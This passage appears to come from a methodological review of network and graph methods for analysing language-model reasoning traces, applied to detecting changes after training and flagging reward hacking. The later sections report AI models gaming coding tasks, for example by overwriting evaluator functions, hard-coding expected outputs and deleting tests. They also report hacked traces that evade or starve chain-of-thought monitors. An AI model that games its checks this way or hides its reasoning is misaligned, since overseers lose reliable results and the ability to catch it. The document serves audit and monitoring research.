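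This test doesn't fully support that conclusion. All ten of the most informative sequences contain Explore, and the ordinary models hardly explore. GPT-4o averaged 18 tokens of exploration per response, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 1,748. A model that rarely explores can't often move from exploring to monitoring, so a simple count of Explore sentences might have separated the groups as well. Response length is another problem, because a response of 12,000 tokens has many more chances to contain any given sequence than one of 700.

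The study's work on correct answers is more useful to an auditor. The researchers took 500 traces from five open reasoning models and described each with 75 numbers: three measures of length, the share of tokens with each of the eight labels, and the frequency of each of the 64 possible transitions. They then fitted a lasso logistic regression, which gives each number a coefficient, sets weak coefficients to zero, and combines the remaining numbers into a probability that the answer is correct.

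The share of the trace spent exploring had the largest coefficient, which was negative (−0.54). Moving from Explore to Monitor (+0.41) or to Analyze (+0.31) was associated with correct answers, while moving from Explore to Verify (−0.45) or straight to Answer (−0.41) was associated with wrong ones. The researchers suggest that in successful traces the model responds to uncertainty by pausing or returning to the analysis, whereas in unsuccessful ones it checks or adopts an idea before the idea is fully formed.

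Some pairs of codes had opposite coefficients in the two directions:

| Pair | One direction | The other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and Analyze | Monitor → Analyze: +0.28 | Analyze → Monitor: −0.26 |
| Read and Verify | Read → Verify: +0.27 | Verify → Read: −0.25 |

ENA would add the two directions together. If these coefficients are right, one direction is associated with success and the other with failure, so the combined connection might seem unrelated to correctness. This risk is the best available argument for using directed networks on reasoning traces.

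It is not yet a strong argument, because the paper reports no accuracy for the regression and no test on traces left out of the fitting. Its 86 percent accuracy figure is for GPT-5's sentence labels. With 75 numbers and 500 traces, some coefficients could easily reflect noise. The lasso also tends to pick one of several closely related measures and drop the others, so a different sample might produce a different list.

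Difficulty is another possible explanation. Hard problems probably lead models to explore more and make more mistakes, in which case exploration would predict errors without causing them. To check, the researchers could fit the regression on some problems and test it on others, then do the same without the transitions. If length and code shares alone predicted correctness equally well, order would have added nothing to the prediction.

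The same study also recorded order more coarsely by dividing each trace into 25 equal parts and noting where each label tended to fall. Analysis and planning clustered early, calculation in the middle and verification towards the end. An auditor could use such a profile to notice that a new model checks its work halfway through, even if the transitions from one label to the next stay the same.

### Nested elements and their link to success

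The Schoenfeld scheme gives each sentence one label and treats the labels as a single sequence. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* allows reasoning moves to overlap. The paper was first posted in November 2025 and now covers 192,212 traces from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud.

Its codebook has 28 elements drawn from cognitive science, in four groups: properties that sound reasoning should have, such as logical coherence; forms of self-management, such as setting goals; ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause and effect; and operations such as verification and backtracking. GPT-4.1 marked the spans of text that show each element and scored the element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2).

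The researchers turned each trace into a graph whose edges record how spans relate to each other:

- NEXT means that one span follows another.
- CONTAINS means that at least 80 percent of one span lies inside another.
- PARALLEL means that two spans cover nearly the same text.

A model might check one number in the middle of a long derivation, making the check part of the derivation, or it might check the result afterwards. ENA could count both as the same connection between deriving and checking.

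To link these graphs to correct answers, the paper uses normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). This compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

NPMI is 0 if x and y are independent, 1 if they only ever occur together, and −1 if they never do. Suppose 600 of 1,000 traces are correct, and 300 of the 400 traces that contain goal-setting are correct. Then p(x, y) is .3, whereas it would be .4 × .6 = .24 if goal-setting and correctness were independent. The NPMI is log(.3/.24) / −log(.3), or about .19, a modest positive association.

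For each type of problem, the researchers built two summary graphs of up to seven elements. The typical graph starts with the element that most often comes first and repeatedly follows the most common edge to a new element. The successful graph starts with the opening element that has the highest NPMI with success, then follows the edges with the highest NPMI. On the two problem types that the paper illustrates, the successful graph began with selective attention (picking out the relevant details), while the typical graph began with forward chaining (reasoning from known facts towards a solution). Forward chaining came first in 36 percent of traces on algorithmic problems and in 45 percent on problems that require a diagnosis and a remedy.

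Each step in these summary graphs is chosen separately, so it is possible that no trace contains the whole sequence. An auditor should look for complete traces that resemble the graph before presenting it as the way the model reasons.

The researchers tested whether the successful graphs were useful by turning them into written advice and adding it to the prompt. They used 15 models and 50 problems of each of 11 types. For the five most capable models, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points overall and by 9.7 points on ill-structured problems, such as dilemmas. It fell by 3.6 points for the five least capable. The average gain across all 15 models was 0.9 points, with a standard error of 0.6.

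An experiment like this is better evidence than a correlation, and the gains for capable models are substantial. But the experiment compared advice with no advice, so it doesn't show that the order of the steps mattered. Advice that listed the same seven elements in random order would be a good control.

Grading is also a concern, particularly for the ill-structured problems. GPT-4.1 both coded the traces and judged the answers, using a response from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reference when a problem had no checkable answer. A model that covers many angles may give GPT-4.1 more elements to mark in the trace and also write the sort of answer that GPT-4.1 rates highly.

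### How human and model traces differ

To compare people with models, the researchers wrote 30 problems that needed no special expertise. People solved them aloud, and 15 models each produced one trace per problem. Every element in the human traces also appeared in the model traces, and 25 of the 28 were more common in the model traces after adjusting for length. Awareness of the situation and awareness of one's own knowledge and abilities were more common in the human traces.

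Part of this difference may come from comparing speech with writing. According to the paper, people thinking aloud skip steps they find automatic. The adjustment for length is also mild, because it divides the score by the logarithm of the length. A trace of 10,000 characters is ten times as long as one of 1,000, but its score is divided by a number only a third larger.

On a scale from 0 to 2, logical coherence averaged 1.81 in correct human traces and 1.02 in incorrect ones. Models wrote coherently whether or not they were right, with a gap of only 0.18, so an auditor can't count on incoherence as a warning sign.

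Verification looks more promising, since it averaged 0.79 in correct model traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones. But the 30 problems ranged from story problems with definite answers to open-ended case analyses, and models checked their work much less on the open-ended ones. If they also got more of those wrong, the type of problem would explain some of the gap. Comparing correct and incorrect traces on the same problem would show whether it does.

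### Graphs of which step depends on which

All the methods so far rely on where codes occur in the text. A reasoning graph can link a decision to hard-code an answer with a sentence that acts on it much later, because its edges represent dependence instead of distance.

Lee and colleagues divide a trace into steps and give each step one of eight labels, such as planning, reasoning, assumption or reflection. In their graph, each edge runs from an earlier step to a later one and has one of 14 labels. For example, an "infer" edge connects a premise to its result, and an "attack" edge connects a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. Two human coders separately labeling the same trace agreed closely about the edges (α = .92). The researchers then used language models to build graphs for 1,260 traces on mathematics, science and argumentation from five models.

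These graphs can show whether a mistake mattered. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6 percent of erroneous steps had no path to the final answer, usually because the model abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0 percent contributed to an answer that was still correct, and only 14.4 percent led to a wrong one. A monitor that flagged every error would mostly flag steps that played no part in the written argument for the final answer.

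The figure for unused errors depends heavily on the quality of the edges, because an error looks unused if the model misses one edge on its only path to the answer. With a detection rate of 90 percent per edge, a model would recover the whole of a five-edge path only 59 percent of the time. Against the human-coded traces, the best language model's edges had an F1 of only .646. The researchers measured a much higher F1, .869, when they corrected 30 of the automatic graphs by hand, but they started from the model's edges and may have overlooked missing ones.

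The graphs also record what a model wrote about its own earlier steps. Steps that later received a positive comment were correct 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.2 percent for those that received an uncertain comment and 45.6 percent for those that received a negative one. An auditor could use these comments to decide which steps to read first. ENA might show that doubt and calculation often occur together, but it wouldn't identify which calculation the model doubted.

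Lee and colleagues' results concern individual steps. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) relate the shape of a whole graph to performance in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*. They split a trace at blank lines and have a language model group neighbouring pieces into larger steps, such as "solve equations" or "final verification". The model then judges whether each step supports, contradicts or is independent of each later step. It repeats these judgements until the estimate is stable, and an edge remains only if one kind of relation clearly outweighs the other.

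Four measures describe the resulting graph:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Exploration density | number of edges divided by n(n − 1), for n steps |
| Branching ratio | share of steps with more than one outgoing edge |
| Convergence ratio | share of steps with more than one incoming edge |
| Linearity | share of steps with no more than two edges in total |

Suppose a model restates a problem, solves it in two separate ways, compares the results and answers. The graph has five steps and five edges, so its density is 5/20, or .25. Only the restatement branches and only the comparison converges, so the branching and convergence ratios are both .2. The comparison is also the only step with more than two edges, which gives a linearity of .8.

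Xiong and colleagues report that density, branching and convergence correlate strongly with models' performance. But density is hard to interpret because it falls as a trace gets longer. In Lee and colleagues' data, the average number of incoming edges per step stayed between 1.3 and 2.0, while the average graph size ranged from 29 to 456 steps. With 1.6 incoming edges per step, density is about .08 in a 20-step graph and .04 in a 40-step graph. Xiong and colleagues also cite studies in which longer traces were less accurate, so density could predict performance simply because short traces are denser and more often correct. This is less of a problem for branching and convergence because they are shares of steps.

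### Many traces of the same problem

Another approach studies the whole range of reasoning traces a model produces for a single prompt. Its proponents call this collection a global chain of thought. Because the traces all concern the same problem, an algorithm can group sentences with nearly the same meaning, such as "2 divides the product" and "so the product is even".

In the main experiments, researchers sampled 1,000 traces per prompt and split them into short pieces. The first stage of clustering merged two groups only if every piece in one was similar to every piece in the other. In the second stage, a language model judged the borderline cases, and groups merged if enough judgements agreed. An earlier version merged groups more freely, which produced long chains where each piece resembled the next but the first had little to do with the last.

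Each group became a node, and each trace became a path through the nodes. The resulting graphs took up about 35 times less space than the original text. To test whether the graphs had kept anything important, the researchers cut traces off partway and used the graph to predict how often the model would reach the correct answer from there. They based each prediction on the 20 complete traces whose paths best matched the partial one, and found the true rate by having the model continue from each cut 150 times.

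On six test puzzles, the graph predicted about as well as Gemini 3 Pro given 20 sample traces. It did much better than similar methods that skipped the clustering, which suggests that the clusters are meaningful. But the researchers acknowledge that no method did very well. Always predicting 50 percent beat several of the alternatives. The partial traces also came from the 1,000 traces used to build the graph. Unless the researchers excluded the original of each partial trace, one of the graph's 20 matches already contained the ending, which gave the graph a small advantage over Gemini.

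A second, coarser method identifies the strategies a model uses. In one puzzle, the model must work out how many binary digits are needed to write the hexadecimal number 66666. It can convert the number to decimal and compare it with powers of two, or count four binary digits for each hexadecimal digit and drop the leading zero. A language model read about 100 traces and listed phrases typical of each strategy, and a program then searched for those phrases in all 1,000 traces. In many traces, the model switched between the two strategies several times, apparently to check the result.

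An auditor could do the same with a programming task that has a known flaw in its tests. A thousand attempts might show several ways to exploit the flaw, including one that isn't in any codebook. But this method can't easily compare a model's reasoning across tasks, because the clusters are specific to each task. A cluster of sentences about leap years, for example, has no counterpart in a task about sorting names.

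### Choosing a representation

For the task of counting the days between two dates, an auditor's question largely determines what to record:

| Question | Suitable representation |
|---|---|
| Does the new model mention the tests more often? | Code counts |
| Does it mention them near its plans or near its checks? | ENA |
| Does it usually read the tests before or after writing a special case? | Ordered network |
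| What does it do immediately after a test fails? | Transition probabilities |
| Did its decision to copy the expected numbers lead to the final program? | Reasoning graph |
| How many different ways does it approach this one task? | Clusters of many traces |

Any of these methods can be combined with the outcome. The auditor runs each program on dates that the model never saw, uses the result to label the whole trace, and can then use a regression to test whether counts, connections or transitions predict that label.

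More detail also means more ways to find a difference by chance. The eight step labels and 14 edge labels in Lee and colleagues' scheme allow 896 combinations of a step, an edge and another step, although many of them make no sense. An auditor with 50 hacked traces can't reliably estimate how often most of those combinations occur, but may have enough data to compare a dozen code counts. If the question is about order, it would be better to choose two or three transitions in advance, such as from reading the tests to writing a special case, and test only those.

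## Detecting changes in reasoning after training

A developer who trains a model further on programming tasks may want to know whether its reasoning has changed, for instance whether it now refers to the tests while planning as well as while checking. An auditor can compare two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and generate as many traces as necessary from each. But training can also change the model's wording, the length of its traces and which problems it gets right, and each of these can change an ENA network.

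### Setting up the comparison

Both checkpoints should get the same prompts, because the mix of codes depends heavily on difficulty. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode spent 10.5 percent of its tokens verifying on olympiad problems and 55.9 percent on grade-school ones. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) shows how easily comparing results on different questions can mislead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, and an early model scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on English ones, but the English questions were easier. When they used the same questions and varied only the language of the trace, the difference shrank to 1.4 points, well within chance.

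d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed much of the design an auditor would need. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with reinforcement learning and tested it every 50 steps, at 20 checkpoints in all. Each checkpoint attempted the same 500 mathematics problems eight times at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the output is), which gave 320,000 traces. GPT-4o applied one fixed rubric to the traces in random order, looking for places where the model dropped one strategy for another. It found such shifts in 2.6 percent of the mathematics traces, and they did not become more common with training. However, accuracy rose only from 31 to 35 percent, so there was little learning for the traces to reflect.

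The auditor should write the codebook from traces of both checkpoints and then freeze it. A codebook based only on the old checkpoint would have no code for a new habit. The coder has to stay the same too. If the coder is a language model that its provider may update, the auditor can check for drift in its labels by having it recode some old traces each time.

Coders should not know which checkpoint wrote a trace, because knowing could lead them to find the changes they expect. Removing file names and shuffling the traces is easy, but the text itself may reveal the checkpoint. In *ReasonOps*, Lee and Queen (2026) used a trace's structure and typical phrases to identify which of 12 models wrote it, scoring .987 on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two checkpoints of one model are probably harder to tell apart, but coders might still learn to recognise them.

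To follow several checkpoints, the auditor fits the ENA map once and keeps its centre, axes and node positions for every later checkpoint. The traces used to determine the axis can't also be used to test it. A fixed map makes positions comparable, but it can hide a change in a new direction. For example, the map fitted to the invented traces A and B used the codes problem analysis (P), the grader (G), special-casing (S) and verification (V). A checkpoint that connected only P with G and S with V, equally often, would land at exactly 0 on the first axis, halfway between A and B. It would look like a blend of the two, although it shares no connection with either. The auditor could reveal this by also reporting the distance between the full connection vectors.

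Before trusting the comparison, the auditor should check what it shows when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this for models' answers by comparing two independent samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Kaplan then trains models on data with a known share of harmful advice to see how large the share must be for the test to detect it. For traces, the auditor can use less compute by mixing 5, 10 or 20 percent of the new checkpoint's traces into a batch from the old one and finding the smallest share that the comparison detects.

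### How many independent observations?

Because traces of the same problem resemble each other, extra traces per prompt add less evidence than extra prompts. To see how much less, suppose there are n prompts with m traces each, and a share ρ of the variation in some connection lies between prompts. For estimating the average strength of that connection, the traces are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

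nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ at .3, the formula gives:

| Prompts | Traces per prompt | Total traces | Equivalent independent traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 318 |
| 100 | 256 | 25,600 | 330 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 541 |

Increasing the number of traces per prompt from 50 to 256 barely helps, while doubling the number of prompts helps a great deal. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for clusters of related observations, and the software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters instead of single observations.

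Giving both checkpoints the same prompts also helps, because any effect a prompt has on both cancels out when the auditor compares their average networks for that prompt. Rewordings of a prompt count together with the original as one observation. Kaplan asked 30 questions in six wordings each and counted
them as 30 observations rather than 180.

### Differences between training runs

Using prompts as the unit of analysis is enough to show that two particular checkpoints differ, but not that a training method, such as reinforcement learning, makes models verify less. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The same method with another seed might produce a model that reasons differently, so a claim about the method needs several training runs, with the run as the unit.

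Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from data or training recipe, and it undermined five conclusions they had already written down. The traces were steadier in some respects, with typical lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words, but the share of responses without an answer in the requested format ranged from 3 to 41 percent. An auditor therefore can't assume that a connection between ideas is stable across seeds just because it describes reasoning rather than accuracy.

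*What Broke & Why* (2026) measured enough variation between seeds that establishing a 5-point improvement takes 16 runs of each method, and a 2-point improvement takes about a hundred. Large changes in a network would need fewer runs. For example, if training has no real effect on a connection, the chance that all runs strengthen it is 1 in 8 with three runs and 1 in 32 with five.

Few developers will train a large model five times for an audit. An auditor with only one run can still draw a conclusion about the model it produced, which is often the one that matters because people will use it.

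### Fewer paths after reinforcement learning, more after imitation

Nobody seems to have used ENA yet to compare a model before and after training, but researchers have used other structural methods. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning (RL), supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or SFT followed by RL. SFT trains a model to imitate example traces, here from DeepSeek-R1.

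Each model attempted each problem 256 times. The researchers separated correct from incorrect traces, then grouped traces with similar wording and counted each group as one distinct path. The table shows the average number of paths per problem for models with 1.5 billion parameters on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, and for models with 7 billion on the programming tasks in HumanEval:

| Model | AIME: correct | AIME: incorrect | HumanEval: correct | HumanEval: incorrect |
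|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 | 88.2 | 23.6 | 54.4 |
| RL | 3.3 | 46.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| SFT | 22.2 | 82.2 | 48.9 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 3.5 |

Matsutani and colleagues conclude that RL removes incorrect paths while SFT adds correct ones, which would explain why developers get good results from SFT followed by RL.

The counts of incorrect paths are hard to interpret because they depend on accuracy. A model that solves a problem in 200 of 256 attempts can't have more than 56 incorrect paths. If training makes the model more accurate, the count can fall even if its remaining errors are as varied as before. This may be why SFT cut the incorrect paths on HumanEval from 54.4 to 8.4, although the paper describes SFT as preserving them. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of incorrect traces from each model before grouping them, as ecologists do when they compare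 species counts from samples of different sizes.

The evidence that RL narrows reasoning is stronger for correct paths. RL made the base models right more often, which should have produced more correct paths, but their number fell on all three mathematics sets and on HumanEval. Since the groups depend on wording, RL may have made the phrasing more uniform without reducing the variety of methods.

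The researchers also placed sentences from all four kinds of model in one shared space and sorted them into 2,000 clusters. They ranked the clusters by how often a model visited them and fitted

log₁₀ X(R) = α − βR

where X(R) is the share of visits that go to the cluster of rank R. With β at .02, the share falls tenfold every 50 ranks, and with β at .05 it does so every 20. RL made β about 2.5 times as large, while SFT reduced it to about a third. So traces concentrated on fewer kinds of sentence after RL and spread over more after SFT. Some of this may be due to length, since a longer trace has room for more kinds of sentence.

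The study did not control the models' training data, which differed between developers. But the pattern held across several model sizes and families, and the SFT results also held when the researchers fine-tuned a model themselves on another dataset.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) avoids the problem of wording because its small models write their reasoning as explicit puzzle moves, which let the researchers reconstruct each search exactly. During RL, the models tried more alternatives at each point, but their searches became hardly any deeper. This is compatible with the narrowing that Matsutani and colleagues found, because a single trace can try more alternatives while the traces for a problem become more alike.

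### Does better training data widen the graph?

In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built graphs from a model's activations instead of coded text. They averaged the activations over each line of a trace, clustered the averages, and linked the clusters in the order they appeared in the trace. The diameter of such a graph is the length of the shortest path between its two most distant connected clusters.

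The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on two versions of a dataset with 1,000 examples. Diameters were larger after 400 training steps than after 200, and larger with the newer version of the data, which also gave better benchmark results. The researchers suggest that diameter could help developers recognise good training data.

Two versions of one dataset are weak evidence for this conclusion. The newer version raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, which is two more problems out of 30. Diameter also depends on the scale of the activations, so training that made all the activations larger would increase it even if the model visited the same clusters in the same order. And if the newer data taught the model to write longer traces, the model would have had more chances to reach distant clusters.

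Graphs from a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters always contained a cycle, meaning that the model returned to an earlier cluster. When Minegishi and colleagues read the model's output, they found it switching between languages and repeating itself. It is important to read the traces as well as measure the graphs, because cycles like these might otherwise be mistaken for careful rechecking.

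### Does a distilled model reason like the original?

Distillation trains a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In *Cognitive Flow*, Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with three of its students on 748 mathematics questions. They had a language model derive labels, such as "verification", from 1,000 steps of the teacher's traces and used the same labels for every model. A second language model assigned one label to each step, and its labels agreed well with a human's on 150 steps (κ = .836).

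The researchers compared each model's transition probabilities with the teacher's using cosine similarity and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and rises as they differ more. As a control, they included QwQ-32B, which is not a student of DeepSeek-R1 and learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

| Level | Similarity, students | Similarity, control | Divergence, students | Divergence, control |
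|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | .80 to .83 | .96 | 1.36 to 1.83 | .27 |
| High school | .94 to .96 | .96 | .07 to .11 | .07 |
| College | .93 to .95 | .96 | .29 to .78 | .26 |

The students resembled the teacher closely on high-school questions but much less on elementary ones, where they spent about 20 percent fewer tokens on verification. Matos and colleagues conclude that distillation can transfer a style of reasoning but does not make it adaptable.

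The control, QwQ-32B, weakens the first half of this conclusion. It was as close to the teacher as the students were on high-school questions, so the resemblance there may just reflect how reasoning models usually handle such questions. The difference on elementary questions is more informative. Some of the models were compressed, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the control was compressed as much as one of the students and stayed close to the teacher.

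It is still unclear how significant the change between levels is, because the researchers derived a separate set of labels for each level, so the three rows do not measure quite the same thing. They also don't report how much two samples from the teacher would differ, and divergence can be large when a model has few transitions from some label. On olympiad problems, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* found that even a student with 1.5 billion parameters divided its tokens among the labels much as DeepSeek-R1 did, though it spent a larger share on exploration (13.2 percent against 9.2 percent).

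### Training a model to write less

Long traces are expensive, so developers train models to reason more briefly. The same study compared that small student with three models trained for brevity: L1, ThinkPrune, and a model by Arora and Zanette. The table's last four columns show percentages of tokens.

| Model | Average tokens | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 9,897 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
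| L1 | 2,437 | 18.3 | 34.0 | 15.1 | 7.0 |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 20.8 | 39.4 | 10.7 | 8.4 |
| Arora and Zanette | 5,312 | 28.3 | 36.9 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

The percentages changed because training did not shorten everything equally. L1 and ThinkPrune cut analysis and verification more than the rest, while Arora and Zanette's model mainly cut exploration. This difference is useful to an auditor because a model that skips its checks may cause different problems from one that considers fewer ideas. Only ThinkPrune shifted towards implementation, although the paper says L1 did too.

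The researchers then looked for sequences that the shorter traces had lost. For L1, the sequence that best separated its traces from the original model's was Analyze, Verify, Analyze, with a score of .38. The highest scores for ThinkPrune and for Arora and Zanette's model were .15 and .10. The researchers take this as evidence that L1 lost most of its checking loops and that Arora and Zanette's model largely kept them. But these scores are as sensitive to trace length as the study's comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones, and L1's traces were also the shortest.

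### Three explanations for a changed network

When a network changes after training, the model may be solving problems differently, writing differently, or succeeding on different problems. More than one of these may be true.

Wording alone can change greatly during training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks the word "wait", which coders often take as a sign that a model is monitoring its work. After fine-tuning on reasoning traces, one model wrote it 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of RL, the model did not write it once in three million tokens. In an ENA network, this change might remove many of the connections to the Monitor code, even if the model still reconsidered its steps.

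A paraphrase control tests whether a difference between two checkpoints' networks comes from wording. Another language model rewrites every trace from both checkpoints in the same plain style, keeping each step and its position, and coders label the rewritten text. If the difference between the networks disappears, it was probably a difference in wording. The rewriting might also delete real doubts, so someone has to compare a sample with the originals. The auditor can also run the control in reverse, by rewriting the old checkpoint's traces in the new checkpoint's style. If that alone moves the old network towards the new one, the coders are reacting to style.

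If training changes which problems a model solves, the average network can change even if nothing else does. Suppose the connection between verifying and answering has a strength of 0.6 in correct traces and 0.2 in incorrect ones, both before and after training. If accuracy rises from 30 to 70 percent, the average strength rises from 0.32 to 0.48. To rule this out, the auditor compares correct traces from before training with correct traces from after it, and does the same for incorrect traces, within each prompt.

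D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that, at one temperature, mathematics traces with a change of strategy were correct 11.8 percentage points less often than those without. Adjusting for the problem and the training step reduced the difference to about 6 points. But matching on correctness leaves out any problem that the old checkpoint never solved, and a new way of reasoning might appear there first. The auditor should report those problems separately.

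If a difference survives both checks, the model may be solving problems differently, or it may be doing the same things for longer. To distinguish the two, the auditor should compare traces of similar length for the same prompt. But length is partly a sign of difficulty. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their base model was right 82.5 percent of the time when its trace was under 400 words and 72.3 percent when it was longer. If training has made traces much shorter, matching on length will pair the new checkpoint's hardest attempts with the old one's easiest, so it is best to report results with and without matching.

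Comparing the final answers can also help. If the old checkpoint wrote programs that calculate the number of days between two dates, and the new one writes programs that look the number up in a table, the method has changed, regardless of how the traces describe it.

### When the network does not change

A model may have changed after training even if its reasoning traces haven't. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to questions about self-interest and harmful requests hardly changed until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share increased. When the model did reason, its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so reading the traces would probably not have revealed the problem.

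An auditor who finds no difference should state how large a change the comparison could have detected, and should also test the model's answers with reasoning switched off. This matters even more if the training may have taught the model to leave its reasons out of the trace.

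## Flagging reward hacking

Comparing two checkpoints shows an auditor how a model's reasoning has changed on average, but flagging reward hacking requires judging each trace separately. Coding tasks would be a good place to start because researchers have built several sets of them with known loopholes.

### How the audit would work

The auditor would begin with traces already known to be honest or hacked. *Steering RL Training* provides an environment in which Qwen3-4B can earn its reward either by solving a programming problem or by overwriting the function that evaluates the solution. In every observed run, the model learned to overwrite the function within about 100 training steps without being prompted to cheat, and then did so 79 percent of the time. EleutherAI, a research organisation, provides a more varied set of 1,200 problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem comes with a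 flawed verifier and a secure one, so a program that passes only the flawed verifier is a hack.

Such checks miss some hacks. For example, a model may delete one failing test and still fail another. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, and labelled whether each attempt took a shortcut separately from whether the shortcut worked. On problems with editable tests, most detectors trained only on successful exploits ranked attempted shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work. Bad programs can also pass hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found three programs by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed both the visible and the hidden tests using a heuristic that doesn't solve the general problem. Someone therefore has to read the programs as well as run them.

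Coders would then mark each trace segment for the four codes used in the invented traces A and B: problem analysis (P), the grader (G), special-casing an input (S) and verification (V). They would also need the separate codes for quoted instructions and rejected shortcuts.

The simplest score for a new trace is its position on the means-rotation axis, which runs from the average honest trace to the average hacked one, so higher scores suggest hacking. Suppose there is only one honest example, trace A, in which the model checks its output against the grader's format, and one hacked example, trace B, in which it copies the grader's test pairs. Trace A scores −.58 and trace B scores +.58. A new trace whose only connection is between the grader and special-casing would score +.39, even though that connection should be the plainest sign of hacking. Trace B scores higher because it also happens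 to connect problem analysis with verification, and this accidental connection counts as evidence of hacking. With hundreds of examples, most such accidents would average out.

The auditor would set the threshold using honest traces not used to fit the axis, for example so that 5 percent of them exceed it. The final test should use new problems and, if possible, new kinds of exploit. It should also compare hacked and honest attempts at the same problem, as Jiang and colleagues did. Some problems are easier to cheat on than others, so a detector could otherwise look accurate just by recognising the problem.

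### What the connections would have to add

Honest programmers also read tests to learn the output format and run them to find mistakes. The audit's hypothesis is that honest and hacked traces may mention the grader equally often, but connect it to verification when the model is checking its work and to special-casing when the model is fitting the program to the tests.

If code counts separated hacked from honest traces equally well on new problems, the hypothesis would be wrong, or at least unnecessary. This could easily happen, because a trace in which a model plans to hard-code the expected outputs will probably contain more about special cases and less about the problem, and the counts would reflect both differences.

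Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier to detect reward hacking from word frequencies in the final program and test files. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen honest attempt, was .953 (.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Qwen3-8B, prompted to act as a monitor, reached .785. It did much worse than the classifier when the model being monitored could edit the tests (.672 against .946), but slightly better when that model could not (.995 against .967). Neither detector read reasoning traces, so the result does not show that word counts would do as well there. Still, it suffices to show that an AUC above .9 would not prove that connections between ideas are useful.

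If a trace monitor flagged reward hacking as well as the network did, most of the reason for the audit would be gone, though the hypothesis about connections could still be true. A monitor needs no codebook, window or labelled examples, and it can quote the sentence that led it to flag the trace.

### How good are trace monitors?

Results vary widely. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested simple prompted monitors on human-reviewed agent runs. The best monitor reached an AUC of .96 for detecting reward hacking. Rewriting the traces to be shorter, vaguer or in several languages made little difference.

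Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, got a very different result. They trained three models on each of three tasks, once with a reward that matched the instructions and once with one that contradicted them. In the coding task, for example, the contradictory reward went only to programs that passed some tests and failed others. The prompts were the same under both rewards, so the monitor could not detect hacking from a hint in the prompt. The monitor flagged only 18 percent of the hacked attempts on average.

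In their traces, the models mostly kept discussing the task as stated. A model that had learned to exceed a word limit would still plan to stay within it, then might write an answer three times too long. In some of the coding runs, the trace shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Using a much stronger monitor raised the two overall detection scores by only .09 and .12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The contrast between these studies limits where a co-occurrence audit could help. If a trace openly discusses the hack, a monitor can already find it, and if the trace doesn't mention the hack, coders have nothing to mark. A trace like "Output code" would produce an empty network. The audit could therefore help only with traces in which the signs of a hack are present but so scattered that no single passage looks suspicious.

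There is some evidence that monitors struggle with subtle cases. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested monitors on 517 synthetic coding conversations, written to make the hacks hard to spot. GPT-5.2 scored 45 percent when it judged conversations one at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several. These are F1 scores, which also count false alarms, although the paper sometimes describes them as the share of hacks detected. Comparison evidently helps, and ENA is a method for comparing. But the improvement came from showing the monitor more conversations, which is much easier than building networks, and newer models may need less help.

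For coding tasks, another alternative is a judge that reads only the finished program. Gabor and colleagues gave language models the problem and the solution file from 308 attempts, 12 of them confirmed hacks. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 missed no known hacks and raised one false alarm. People had mainly checked solutions that some detector had already flagged, so some hacks may have gone undetected. Still, an auditor hardly needs the trace to see what is wrong with a program that contains a table of three dates and three answers.

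### Searching for suspicious words

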